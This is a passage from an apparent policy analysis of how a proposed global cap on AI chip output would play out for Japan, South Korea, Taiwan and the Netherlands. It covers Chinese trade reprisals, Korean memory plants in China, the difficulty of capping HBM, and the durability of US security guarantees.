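China's first reprisals hit consumer trade. Within weeks it again banned Japanese seafood, having only recently lifted an earlier ban, and told tour operators to send fewer people to Japan. It added visa limits in December, according to RANE's *A New Leader in Japan and an Old Feud With China* (2026). In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, noted that the commerce ministry did not say which products. China tightened the controls twice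 more in February, and in June it restricted exports to 40 Japanese organisations.

China's exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell by 98% in the first nine months of 2026, from 887 tonnes to 18, according to Chinese customs data in *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026). Yttrium matters for chips because toolmakers use it to coat the inside of etching machines, which Tokyo Electron sells. Exports of some forms of tungsten, a metal used in cutting tools, fell to zero in January. China also stopped sending dysprosium and terbium, which are used in strong magnets, according to *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (The Straits Times, 2026).

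Even so, Beijing limited the damage. Light rare earths still reach Japan, and The Straits Times' report suggests that China wanted to hurt Japan without provoking the United States. An early estimate in investingLive's *China curbs rare-earth exports to Japan* (2026) put possible losses from lasting curbs at around $17 billion, or about 0.4% of Japan's GDP. By October Japan had reportedly asked Washington to help persuade China to relax the controls because it feared a yttrium shortage. China's foreign ministry replied that the controls were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" (Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026)).

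Takaichi has still not retracted her words. She shook hands with Xi in Shenzhen in November but held no formal talks with him. Japanese companies are changing their suppliers more than their customers. Mitsubishi Materials gets about 70% of its tungsten feedstock from recycling and wants to reach 100% by 2030. Yet in an October survey by PwC Japan, 49% of firms planned to keep their Chinese operations unchanged, up from 39% a year earlier, and the share considering moving production or procurement elsewhere fell from 26% to 23%.

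### South Korea and the THAAD missile battery

China punished South Korea most severely for agreeing in July 2016 to host THAAD, an American missile defence system. South Korea wanted protection from North Korea, but China said the system's radar could see deep into Chinese territory. The retail group Lotte then gave up a golf course as the site, and in early 2017 Chinese inspectors closed most of its supermarkets in China, usually for breaking fire rules. China also stopped group tours to South Korea and kept Korean pop music and television off its screens.

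Chinese visitors to South Korea fell from about 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017. Hyundai and Kia lost over a third of their sales in China, although they were already losing ground to Chinese carmakers. In spring 2017, the Hyundai Research Institute forecast a cost for the year of 8.5 trillion won to South Korea, about 0.5% of its GDP, and 1.1 trillion won to China.

In October 2017 China and South Korea agreed to repair relations. South Korea's foreign minister had just told parliament that the country was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join the American missile defence network and would not turn its cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. South Korea kept the existing battery. China restored group tours in stages and lifted the last limits only in 2023, after Lotte had sold its supermarkets in China.

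Throughout its boycott of South Korea, China kept buying Korean memory chips, and South Korea's total exports to China rose in 2017. Chinese factories needed the chips to make phones and computers, whereas Chinese tourists could go to Thailand instead of South Korea. A cap would reduce the supply of AI chips, which China already has trouble buying, so Beijing would have less to lose by boycotting the countries that agreed to it.

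China could also punish Korean firms directly for helping Washington. In October 2025 it banned dealings with five American subsidiaries of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, accusing them of assisting a US investigation into Chinese shipping. It suspended that ban too after the Busan meeting.

### Taiwan

Taiwan faces Chinese pressure whatever it does about chips. A 2010 trade agreement between the two lowered tariffs on several hundred products. China cancelled the lower rates on 12 petrochemicals from January 2024, and on another 134 products, roughly 2% of Taiwan's exports, on 15 June 2024, less than a month after President Lai took office. In July 2025 China barred exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese organisations, mostly makers of aircraft and drones.

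The listing came a few weeks after Taiwan restricted sales to Huawei and SMIC. It may have been retaliation, but all the targets were linked to defence, and China said it listed them for supporting Taiwanese independence. China has also held large military drills around the island, including in August 2022, May 2024, April 2025 and December 2025, but it tied these to visits, speeches and arms sales rather than to chips.

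None of the trade measures applied to semiconductors. After Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that Taiwan was considering controls on AI chip sales to all of China, the state-run Global Times quoted a mainland expert who said the policy would turn Taiwan into a "hollowed-out island" (*Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland*, 2026). China does not seem to have responded with trade measures, probably because its own electronics industry depends on ordinary Taiwanese chips.

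Even so, the share of Taiwan's exports going to China and Hong Kong fell from about 44% in 2020 to less than a third in 2024. Most of that shift comes from American demand for AI servers, so a cap on AI chips would reverse some of it. Taiwan would then depend more on the Chinese market just as it was accepting a treaty that Beijing had either helped write or opposed.

### The plan to keep Chinese designs away from TSMC

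In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that China's commerce ministry was asking companies whether to bar foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips from Chinese designs. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) lists Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance among the designers. Some in the industry warned that tighter controls on AI technology would slow innovation and cause Chinese companies to lose customers abroad.

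China has not announced such a ban. The closest it has come is a draft export catalogue, published on 16 October, that would restrict exports of design technology for 2.5D and 3D AI chips, which combine several pieces of silicon side by side or in a stack (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). A Chinese designer has to send its design files to a foreign fab, so each order it places there might need a Chinese licence.

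This would do little to punish Taiwan. A month later, the new American rules led TSMC to halt many of the same orders, The Straits Times reported, and other customers are waiting for the capacity. The plan makes more sense as a way to move Chinese designers to SMIC. Beijing has already told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips, and since December 2025 it has required chipmakers to buy at least half of their equipment at home. Because Beijing is choosing to give up TSMC, it has less reason to spare the company in a dispute.

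### Which reprisals worked

| State and trigger | What the government changed | What China eased |
|---|---|---|
| Japan and the Netherlands: chip tool controls, 2023 | Nothing, and both later tightened them | Granted licences but kept the rule |
| South Korea: THAAD, 2016–17 | Gave three assurances but kept the battery | Most measures, over six years |
| Netherlands: Nexperia, 2025 | The minister suspended his order, but the court kept its own | Resumed civilian exports within weeks |
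| Japan: remarks on Taiwan, 2025 | Nothing | Nothing of importance so far |
| Taiwan: its elected government | Nothing | Nothing of importance so far |

China got the most when it asked for something the other government could easily give up, such as a promise about future missile batteries, and got nothing when giving in would have meant public humiliation or a change in who governs Taiwan.

Among studies of earlier cases, *Paying a Visit* (2013), by Andreas Fuchs and Nils-Hendrik Klann, found that countries whose leaders received the Dalai Lama exported less to China afterwards, but that the effect was gone by the second year. *Too big to fault?* (2020), by Ivar Kolstad, found that after a Chinese dissident won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, Norwegian exports to China fell and Norway's votes on human rights at the United Nations moved closer to China's. *Deny, Deflect, Deter* (2023), a set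 of case studies by Matthew Reynolds and Matthew Goodman of CSIS, concluded that targets of Chinese economic coercion usually lost little and seldom made major concessions.

Japan is the clearest example of a country that diversified after China targeted it. In 2010 China cut off rare earth exports to Japan during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had arrested. Japan released him within weeks, then spent years on recycling and on a mine in Australia, and its dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from around 90% to around 60%. That was not enough to protect it in 2026. The G7 countries, including Japan, have promised to rely on no single country for more than 60% of their rare earths by 2030.

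These studies cover goods like salmon and machinery, and governments that wanted to keep doing whatever had annoyed Beijing. But many ministers and companies in the chip states would probably already want to reject a cap, so a fairly small Chinese threat might be enough to stop those states from signing. American officials would find it hard to tell whether South Korea or the Netherlands had given in to Chinese pressure or used it as an excuse.

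### What Beijing has said about limits

Chinese officials often say that humans must stay in control of AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, included this principle. It also opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, a clear reference to American chip controls. In November 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of abusing export controls and said the latest rules ran "counter to the consensus" between the two governments.

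China's October draft catalogue would restrict exports of AI models with 2 trillion parameters or more, and the commerce ministry gave "ensuring that AI remains under human control" as one of the catalogue's aims (Chan 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). China has thus used the danger of uncontrolled AI to justify withholding technology from foreigners, but not to justify making less of anything at home.

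In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance. They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). No Chinese official seems to have proposed a limit on chip output or publicly responded to the idea. China's subsidies and purchasing rules are all meant to raise its own production.

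### If the cap left China out

No supporter of a cap would accept one that bound everyone except China, since Chinese chipmakers could then catch up. If China stayed outside either plan for a cap, it would face a far stricter version of the controls it already resents, enforced by the four states. I expect it would respond by bringing back the 0.1% rare earth rule and treating each of the four at least as harshly as it has treated Japan.

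China would probably respond the same way to a cap that included it but locked in its lag. If a treaty divided AI chip output by past production, China would get only about 1–2% of the world total by Feith's estimates, perhaps for decades. Beijing would reject such a treaty and might punish the governments that helped draft it.

Chinese fabs would gain customers too. Assuming the same elasticity of 2 as earlier, a 30% cut in everyone else's output would raise prices by about 20%, making Huawei's weaker chips worth buying in countries that cannot get Nvidia's. The gains would take time, though. A 30% cut would remove about 2 million of this year's 6.89 million American-designed B300-equivalents, and Huawei would have to add 13 to 33 times its present output to replace them. CSIS estimates that domestic suppliers meet only about 1% of Chinese fabs' lithography needs.

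Chinese firms might benefit sooner at home and in ordinary chips. TrendForce expects them to supply half of China's AI chips in 2026, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. CSIS also reports that China has about half of the world's capacity for older types of chip, after expanding four times as fast as demand. So if Samsung moved idle AI lines to cheaper products, a Chinese competitor might well already be selling those products below cost.

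### If China signed

Once Beijing had accepted a cap on its own fabs, it would want TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix to keep to theirs. It could then use its leverage to support the cap, by threatening Japan's yttrium supply, the parts and magnets that Dutch suppliers need, and South Korea's memory factories in China. Washington would also support the cap, so a government that resisted could not ask the Americans for help the way Japan did in October.

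Beijing could also offer rewards that require little sacrifice, such as resuming yttrium and dysprosium exports to Japan, restoring Taiwan's lower tariffs or dropping the court cases over Nexperia. Japan would value this most, though Takaichi would find it hard to present the return of normal trade as a gain when China had cut it off. China could stop the shipments again, and a treaty body would struggle to prove that it had broken a promise because it often acts through slow licences and unexplained inspections.

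The chip states would bear much of the burden of getting China to sign, because Beijing would surely demand more than 1–2% of the total. Under an illustrative world cap of 5 million B300-equivalents, a 2% share for China would leave 4.9 million for producers elsewhere, 29% less than they make now. A 20% share would leave them 4 million, a cut of 42%. Chinese fabs would need years before they could fill a 20% quota, and until then part of the cap would go unused while production lines in Taiwan and South Korea stood idle.

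Taiwan would have the least reason to trust the agreement. Beijing would probably refuse to let Taiwan sign as a state, and could present each inspection of a TSMC fab as proof of its authority over the island. China would have good reason to enforce the cap strictly in Taiwan, since a smaller TSMC would also serve its older aim of taking control of the island.

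## South Korea's memory factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China, so South Korea is exposed to pressure from both China and the United States. The factories are subject to Chinese law, but the companies need American permission to bring in new tools. TSMC also has fabs in China but makes only a small share of its chips there.

### What the factories make

Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes NAND, memory that keeps its data when the power is off and is used in phones and data-centre storage drives. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi, near Shanghai, and NAND in Dalian, in the north-east, where it took over an Intel factory in 2021. The shares in this table come from Inquirer's *S. Korean firms get indefinite waiver on US chip gear supplies* (2023).

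| Plant | Owner | Product | Share of the owner's output of that product, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | about 40% |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | about 40% |
| Dalian | SK Hynix | NAND | about 20% |

Wuxi's share has probably fallen since then, because SK Hynix has been adding DRAM lines at home. Both companies make their HBM in South Korea.

Press estimates from 2023 put Samsung's total investment in China at about 33 trillion won and SK Hynix's at about 35 trillion, roughly $25 billion each. SK Hynix paid Intel $8.8 billion for its NAND business, including the Dalian plant, according to *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for SK Hynix's American share listing. In March 2026, SK Hynix had 11,333 full-time staff in China, almost a quarter of its workforce, and 591 in the United States.

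SK Hynix told investors that it depends on a few toolmakers in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan for its key equipment. Under the Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023, a new lithography machine for SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi can require approval from the Dutch or Japanese government as well as the US government. The US government has never allowed the Korean plants in China to have EUV machines, which the newest generations of DRAM require.

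### How American permission kept changing

The American rules of October 2022 required licences for tools going to plants in China that made DRAM at 18 nanometres or finer, or NAND with at least 128 layers, China Daily reported. The rules also covered Korean-owned plants there. Within days the Commerce Department exempted Samsung and SK Hynix for one year, according to KED Global's *US to allow Samsung, SK Hynix to import to China*.

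In October 2023 the department made the permission open-ended by expanding the companies' status as "validated end-users", buyers that American officials have vetted and whose suppliers need no individual licences. The Federal Register notice *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) allows them to receive everything covered by American export rules except EUV equipment, for making NAND in Xi'an and DRAM in Wuxi. The Dalian factory seems to have relied on a similar listing in Intel's name.

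Under the status, the companies could use the tools only for civilian products, needed American approval of their customers, and had to keep records and file reports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023). Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge, called the arrangement "consistent with our close partnership" with South Korea. Choi Sang-mok, a senior presidential secretary in Seoul, announced that the status had no "time limit", The Korea Times (2023) reported. Some analysts still expected the chipmakers to cut production in China, according to KED Global's *Samsung, SK granted indefinite US waiver on chip gear supplies to China* (2023).

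On 29 August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that the status would end on 31 December. The announcement came four days after President Lee's first summit with Trump and a month after South Korea had promised to invest $350 billion in the United States. The department called the status a "Biden-era loophole" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025)). It intended to license tools for running the existing fabs, but not for expanding or upgrading them.

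The South Korean trade ministry said that Washington had told it in advance, and promised to keep working with the Americans to limit the damage, according to The Korea Times' *US to make it harder for SK hynix, Samsung to make chips* (2025). The ministry did not threaten to retaliate. Samsung and SK Hynix received licences for 2026 in December 2025, according to Reuters' *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025). They must now submit a plan each year for the American equipment they expect to need, and the licence limits the quantities. In early November 2026 SK Hynix was still negotiating its licence for 2027.

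These licences are the closest thing to an output cap that South Korean chipmakers already face. They come close to freezing capacity at three plants, and Washington imposed the policy without Seoul's agreement. But Samsung and SK Hynix can still build as much as they like at home, which a worldwide cap would prevent, so their compliance is only modest evidence that they would accept one. They also seem to be getting what they can from the present rules. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both are spending more on equipment for their Chinese NAND plants through 2027.

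### The New York factory that depended on Dalian

In 2026 SK Hynix offered to build factories in the United States in return for a larger one in China. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York. To help pay for them, it wanted to install American tools in an empty cleanroom at its second Dalian plant. The company argued that this was not an expansion because the room already existed (Nam 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*).

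Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times after late August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had seemed excited about the New York plants, but Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, opposed letting more American tools into China to upgrade or expand capacity. The Treasury would also have had to waive its limits on investment in China, and it was waiting for Commerce to decide.

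Commerce never formally refused. On 4 December Solidigm dropped the New York plan, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). One of the report's sources said a slowdown in the NAND market had contributed, so the licences may not have been the only cause. Even so, to keep a limit on one Chinese plant, the Trump administration gave up a large investment of the kind it had been pressing SK Hynix to make.

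In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) argues that Washington's efforts to bring chip factories home and restrict China place a heavy burden on the companies it needs for both. He also quotes a Global Times commentary that urged South Korean chipmakers to resist and accused Washington of leaving South Korea with "much of the commercial and strategic cost".

Washington kept part of its word, since the Korean plants have never had to stop, but it broke its promise about how long their 2023 status would last. That status rested on a Commerce Department rule, which a new administration could revoke with 120 days' notice. If Washington offered Seoul a generous HBM quota or a licence for Wuxi in return for accepting a cap, Korean negotiators would therefore want the offer in a treaty that a later president could not cancel so easily.

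### What China can do to the same plants

China's merger regulator approved the Intel purchase on condition that SK Hynix keep a reasonable pricing policy and production level for five years from December 2021. SK Hynix also had to help competitors enter the Chinese market for data-centre storage drives. The company expected the pricing condition to limit how far it could raise NAND prices in China in 2026, when prices were rising elsewhere. The conditions may not lapse automatically after five years, because SK Hynix would have to apply for a waiver.

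The US limits how much the Dalian plant can grow, and China can object if it makes too little. A cap on AI chips would probably not cover NAND, the type of memory made there. If it did, cutting output at Dalian might satisfy the treaty but break SK Hynix's promise to the Chinese regulator.

China is also gaining some control over technology that Korean firms use. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly licensed patents from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main NAND maker, for bonding wafers together to make denser chips. A draft Chinese rule would require Beijing's approval to export that technology (Downing 2026, *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*). The rule would not cover finished chips.

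Before China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips in 2023, Washington reportedly asked Seoul to discourage its companies from filling any gap. A cap would create many such conflicts. If a Chinese phone maker ran short of memory, for example, Beijing could press SK Hynix to produce more at its Wuxi factory while Washington withheld the tools it needed.

### Where Korean chips go

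China and Hong Kong took about 60% of South Korea's chip exports in 2020 and about half in 2024. Taiwan's share rose from about 6% to about 15% over the same years, largely because SK Hynix sends HBM there for TSMC to package with Nvidia's processors. Since December 2024, American rules have also restricted HBM sales to China. The Chinese market therefore matters less to South Korea than it did, and mostly for sales of ordinary memory.

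The price boom has complicated that trend. SK Hynix's sales subsidiaries in China brought in 19.7% of its revenue in 2025 and 24.3% in the first quarter of 2026, while the American share fell from 68.8% to 64.7%. This is probably because ordinary memory, which Chinese customers can still buy freely, became much more expensive. However, sales by subsidiary do not show where the chips end up, and one quarter may be unusual.

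If a cap reduced HBM sales, South Korea, like Taiwan, would depend more on Chinese customers. China kept buying Korean memory throughout the THAAD dispute, when it had few other suppliers, but more Chinese companies make memory now.

### Why HBM is hard to cap on its own

An HBM stack is a pile of DRAM chips on a base chip, with tiny vertical electrodes running through them. Companies make these chips with largely the same machines they use to make memory for phones and PCs. A treaty could therefore count only the stacks or limit all DRAM.

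Counting stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be much easier. Fabs build the vertical connections into the chips, so nobody can turn ordinary DRAM into HBM afterwards. Inspectors could count the stacks at a small number of plants. But the count would miss AI chips that do not use HBM, such as Qualcomm's AI200, announced in 2025, which uses the type of memory found in phones. Such chips move data more slowly and are better suited to running models than training them, but a strict limit on HBM would encourage designers to improve them.

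A limit on all DRAM would close that gap, but it would make phones, PCs and cars more expensive. It would also cover SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi. SK Hynix has 29.1% of world DRAM sales, according to prospectus figures that INDmoney cites. If Wuxi still makes 40% of the company's DRAM, the plant supplies very roughly a tenth of the world's. If the treaty counted memory by location, that tenth would come out of China's quota. Beijing might prefer to give that share of the quota to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM maker.

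Phone and PC makers would probably welcome a cap on HBM, because it would free factories to make the ordinary memory they buy, but they would surely oppose a cap on all DRAM. In June 2026 some buyers of ordinary memory sued SK Hynix and two other chipmakers in California, alleging that the companies had raised prices since 2022 by cutting output together and moving production lines to HBM. SK Hynix intends to fight the case.

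### The push towards ordinary memory

Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as many wafers as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, so each wafer that a cap frees from HBM can produce about three times as much memory if it is used for ordinary DRAM.

Suppose the three HBM makers process 100 wafers, 30 for HBM and 70 for ordinary DRAM. One wafer yields 1 unit of HBM or 3 units of ordinary DRAM. The table assumes that the companies switch every wafer freed from HBM to ordinary DRAM, and that the price elasticity of demand for ordinary DRAM is 0.5, in line with the earlier finding that memory buyers react weakly to price.

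| Limit | HBM made | Ordinary memory made | Price of ordinary memory | Revenue from ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 210 | 100 | 100 |
| HBM cut by 30% | 21 | 237 | 78 | 89 |
| HBM stopped | 0 | 300 | 49 | 70 |

After a 30% cut, the companies would sell 13% more ordinary memory but earn 11% less from it. As a group, they would do better by leaving the freed lines idle. But each company would gain by filling its own lines, as Japanese firms did when they ignored MITI's first requests in 1986, and an agreement to hold back would risk another antitrust case. Switching the lines would take months and cost money, and demand for phones and PCs might grow enough to absorb some of the extra memory.

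Chinese competitors make the outlook worse. CXMT had only about 4% of world DRAM sales in mid-2025, but SK Hynix now lists it as a major competitor alongside Samsung and Micron. In the example of a 30% cut in HBM, the price of ordinary memory would fall by half instead of 22% if Chinese firms added another 60 units. Low prices would hurt CXMT too, but with the Chinese state's support it could probably outlast its rivals, as the Japanese firms did in 1985.

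Under a cap, SK Hynix would move from its strongest market to a weaker one. It had 56.4% of HBM sales in the first quarter of 2026, about twice its share of DRAM sales overall. NAND would not help much. Its prices fell across all product lines in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027, when YMTC will compete for the same buyers.

The MATCH Act could slow CXMT and YMTC, and Korean firms would have more time if its restrictions stayed in place under a cap. But Beijing would be unlikely to sign a treaty that kept those restrictions, so China's joining could expose South Korea to stronger competition in ordinary memory.

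### What Seoul could ask for

The plants in China make no HBM, so the other parties could offer Seoul generous terms on them without weakening the cap. The most valuable term would be a tool licence that lasted as long as the cap and ended early only if an inspector found a violation. Washington already says it will let the existing fabs run, so it would give up little except the freedom to change that policy each year.

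Seoul would also want to modernise the plants, which Washington has resisted. Newer generations of DRAM get more memory from each wafer, so an upgrade would raise output even if the plants processed no more wafers. South Korea could offer to keep EUV machines and HBM out of China, fix the number of wafers each plant processes, and admit inspectors. These conditions would not be entirely new, since the companies accepted reporting duties and American approval of their customers under the 2023 status. Permission to fill the empty cleanroom in Dalian would be harder to get, since Washington refused it even when $45 billion of American factories were at stake.

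Seoul could ask Beijing for an end to the conditions on the Dalian plant, guaranteed access to YMTC's patents and a promise to keep the plants out of any dispute. That promise would be as hard to enforce as Beijing's other promises on trade. Seoul should also insist that Wuxi's output be counted separately from CXMT's under any limit on ordinary memory.

South Korea's most difficult request would be protection from Chinese memory makers. Beijing would be unlikely to freeze CXMT and YMTC in products that have little to do with AI. South Korea might settle for the right to put duties on Chinese memory sold below cost, and regular inspections to check that CXMT was not secretly making HBM.

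Washington's main objection to larger Korean plants in China is that they add to Chinese capacity outside any limit. Inspectors in Chinese fabs would weaken that objection, so Seoul has the best chance of favourable terms if China signs the cap. If China stayed out, Washington would probably tighten the licences, and Beijing could punish South Korea through the three Korean factories in China.

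## Security guarantees and compensation as the price of consent

Washington and Beijing could easily grant South Korea's requests about its Chinese plants. Security guarantees and compensation would be much harder to grant, but a government that agreed to limit its most profitable industry would need to show voters some of both. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands already have American promises of defence and would bargain for firmer ones. Taiwan would be asking the United States to restore a defence commitment that it ended in 1980.

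### What the four have now

| State | Legal basis | What the United States promises | American troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Treaty of 1960 | To "act to meet the common danger" if someone attacks territory Japan administers | About 55,000 |
| South Korea | Treaty of 1953 | Much the same, for territory South Korea administers | About 28,500 |
| Netherlands | NATO treaty of 1949 | To treat an attack on one member as an attack on all | A few hundred |
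| Taiwan | Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 | To make defensive arms available | No permanent garrison |

None of the three treaties obliges an American president to send soldiers. Each lets the United States leave on a year's notice.

The United States deliberately leaves open whether it would fight to defend Taiwan. According to *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (Wu and Lai, 2026), about half of Taiwanese think it would send soldiers if China invaded and half think it would not. That split has hardly changed in five years. Arms sales are therefore the part of the relationship that Taipei can measure, and the largest sale is stalled.

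In January Congress informally cleared an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, but the White House has not sent the formal notice required next, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*. In May Trump said he was holding the package "in abeyance" and called it "a very good negotiating chip" (Associated Press, *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026)). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in September that arms sales were still under review and that the United States had to weigh them against its own needs (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. arms sales to Taiwan a complex issue, still under review* (2026)).

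The administration blames the hold on the war with Iran, which has used up missiles. A Taiwanese defence scholar whom Wu and Lai interviewed agrees that factories cannot make them fast enough. Shortages explain late deliveries. Taiwan received the first two of 66 F-16V fighters in October and three more in November, although the jets were due in 2024. But sending a formal notice does not use up missiles, and the weapons would take years to arrive anyway, so shortages are a weak reason for withholding one. The hold is also the fourth long disruption in 21 years, as the German Marshall Fund notes, so waiting for another president would not solve Taiwan's problem.

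Other arms sales continue, including an $11 billion package from December 2025. Taiwan's defence minister says Washington has assured him that its policy is unchanged (ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026)).

South Korea has already traded money for security terms. In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), which also covers the $350 billion investment promise, the United States reaffirmed the "enduring presence" of its troops in South Korea and its pledge to deter attacks, with nuclear weapons if necessary. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. Seoul said it would raise defence spending to 3.5% of GDP, buy $25 billion of American arms by 2030 and provide support worth $33 billion for American forces.

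Nine months later, Trump told the Pentagon to "substantially reduce" joint exercises with South Korea, hours before they were due to start. He complained about the cost and about Seoul's refusal to join actions against Iran (Pitas, Lawder and Kim, 2026, *Trump orders Pentagon to cut back military exercises with South Korea*). The two armies cut the drills from 11 days to five (Lee and Kim, 2026, *US, South Korea to cut length, scope of military drills*). In October the allies moved their annual defence meeting to early 2027 (Bahk, 2026, *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027*).

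The troops have stayed, though, and in July the House of Representatives voted 216 to 212 for a defence bill that restricts spending on any cut to American forces in South Korea (임, 2026, *美하원, 국방비 1700조원 승인…주한미군 감축엔 제동*).

Japan's $550 billion deal with the United States included little on defence beyond more purchases of American equipment. Although the Netherlands is a US ally, Trump threatened it and seven other European countries with tariffs in January 2026 because they opposed his plans for Greenland. He dropped the threat within days.

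### Why a promise is hard to trade for an industry

If Taiwan cut its chip output in return for an American promise of defence, it would bear the losses immediately but find out whether the United States would keep the promise only if China attacked. A president can withdraw such a promise in a speech. TSMC could not recover nearly as fast from ten years of idle production lines, because engineers would have retired and suppliers would have closed. The American firms that left the DRAM market in the 1980s never returned, and Japan is now finding it hard to catch up with its chipmaker Rapidus.

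Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Two sides fail to make a bargain that would benefit both because one cannot show that it will keep its word after the other has done its part.

The promise is less likely to hold the longer it has to last. If, for illustration, it had an 80% chance of surviving each presidential term, its chance of surviving five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. MIRI's proposed halt might last longer than five terms.

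The exit terms are also unequal, because Washington can leave its defence treaties without giving anything up, while a chip state that left MIRI's agreement would lose its advanced fabs.

The damage to the industry might be smaller than this suggests, because a cap that held back Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC as firmly as TSMC would leave TSMC in the lead when it ended. The real danger for Taiwan is that the guarantee could lapse while the cap stayed in force, or that a rival could cheat. Washington would risk Taiwan taking the weapons and then secretly restarting its production lines. Inspectors could detect a restart fairly easily, but Taiwan would have no comparable way to check whether a future US president would keep the guarantee.

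### What could make a promise last

Senate ratification of a guarantee, which needs a two-thirds vote, would show that both American parties backed it, but a later president could still end it. The Senate approved a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1955. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end it, because Beijing had made that a condition of diplomatic relations. Senator Barry Goldwater sued, the Supreme Court dismissed the case, and the treaty expired a year after Carter gave notice.

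A law passed in December 2023 bars a president from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. As part of a chip agreement, Congress could apply the same rule to the US defense treaties with Japan and South Korea, which would require no spending. No court has tested the NATO law, and a law of this kind cannot force a president to defend an ally.

A troop deployment is harder to reverse than a promise. Removing the 28,500 American soldiers in South Korea would take months, which would give Congress and Seoul time to object, and an attacker who killed Americans on the first day would probably bring the United States into the war. A legal minimum on troop numbers would therefore be worth more to South Korea than another joint statement. A similar guarantee would not help Taiwan, because Beijing would refuse to sign any agreement that put American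 troops there.

Staged cuts would limit how much a chip state could lose if the promises made to it were broken. Suppose Taiwan agreed to cut output by 30% in five equal steps, each following the delivery of agreed weapons. If deliveries stopped after two steps, Taiwan would have given up 12% of its output instead of 30%. But late deliveries would also delay the cap. Taiwan's F-16s are about two years late, and people who fear that superintelligence is close would not want the cap to wait for them. Stages therefore suit a gradual reduction much better than an emergency halt.

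A right to resume output if the guarantee lapsed would protect Taiwan best, provided the treaty defined a lapse by events anyone could check, such as formal notice to end a defence treaty, a missed arms delivery or a blockade. Idle production lines deteriorate, so the other parties would also have to pay TSMC to maintain its machines and keep its engineers.

This right would conflict with MIRI's withdrawal terms. A compromise might let Taiwan return to its old output while keeping the inspectors in place and the chips on the register. But an American president who disliked the cap could still break it by abandoning Taiwan, since Taiwanese fabs could then fill Nvidia's orders. The treaty would need a different penalty for the United States, perhaps a cut in the share of chips that American companies could buy.

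### Three governments that gave something up

South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine all gave up a nuclear capability under pressure from countries that also offered them protection or assurances. These cases are a poor guide to the economic cost of a cap because, unlike nuclear weapons, a chip industry earns a great deal of money. They are better evidence of how Washington and others treated the promises afterwards.

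South Korea's President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1970–71. In 1975 his government signed a contract with a French company for a plant to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor and to review the whole security relationship. Park cancelled the plant in January 1976.

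The next American president, Carter, weakened the promise that had made the threat effective when he announced a plan in 1977 to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. Generals, members of Congress and the Japanese government objected, and new intelligence showed that North Korea's army was larger than the Americans had thought. Carter suspended the plan in 1979, after a few thousand soldiers had left. Having troops already in the country gave opponents of the withdrawal time to organise. South Korea also remained interested in reprocessing, and in the 2025 fact sheet the United States said it supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing there. Still, South Korea went without the plant for half a century and kept American protection, which is a fairly good result.

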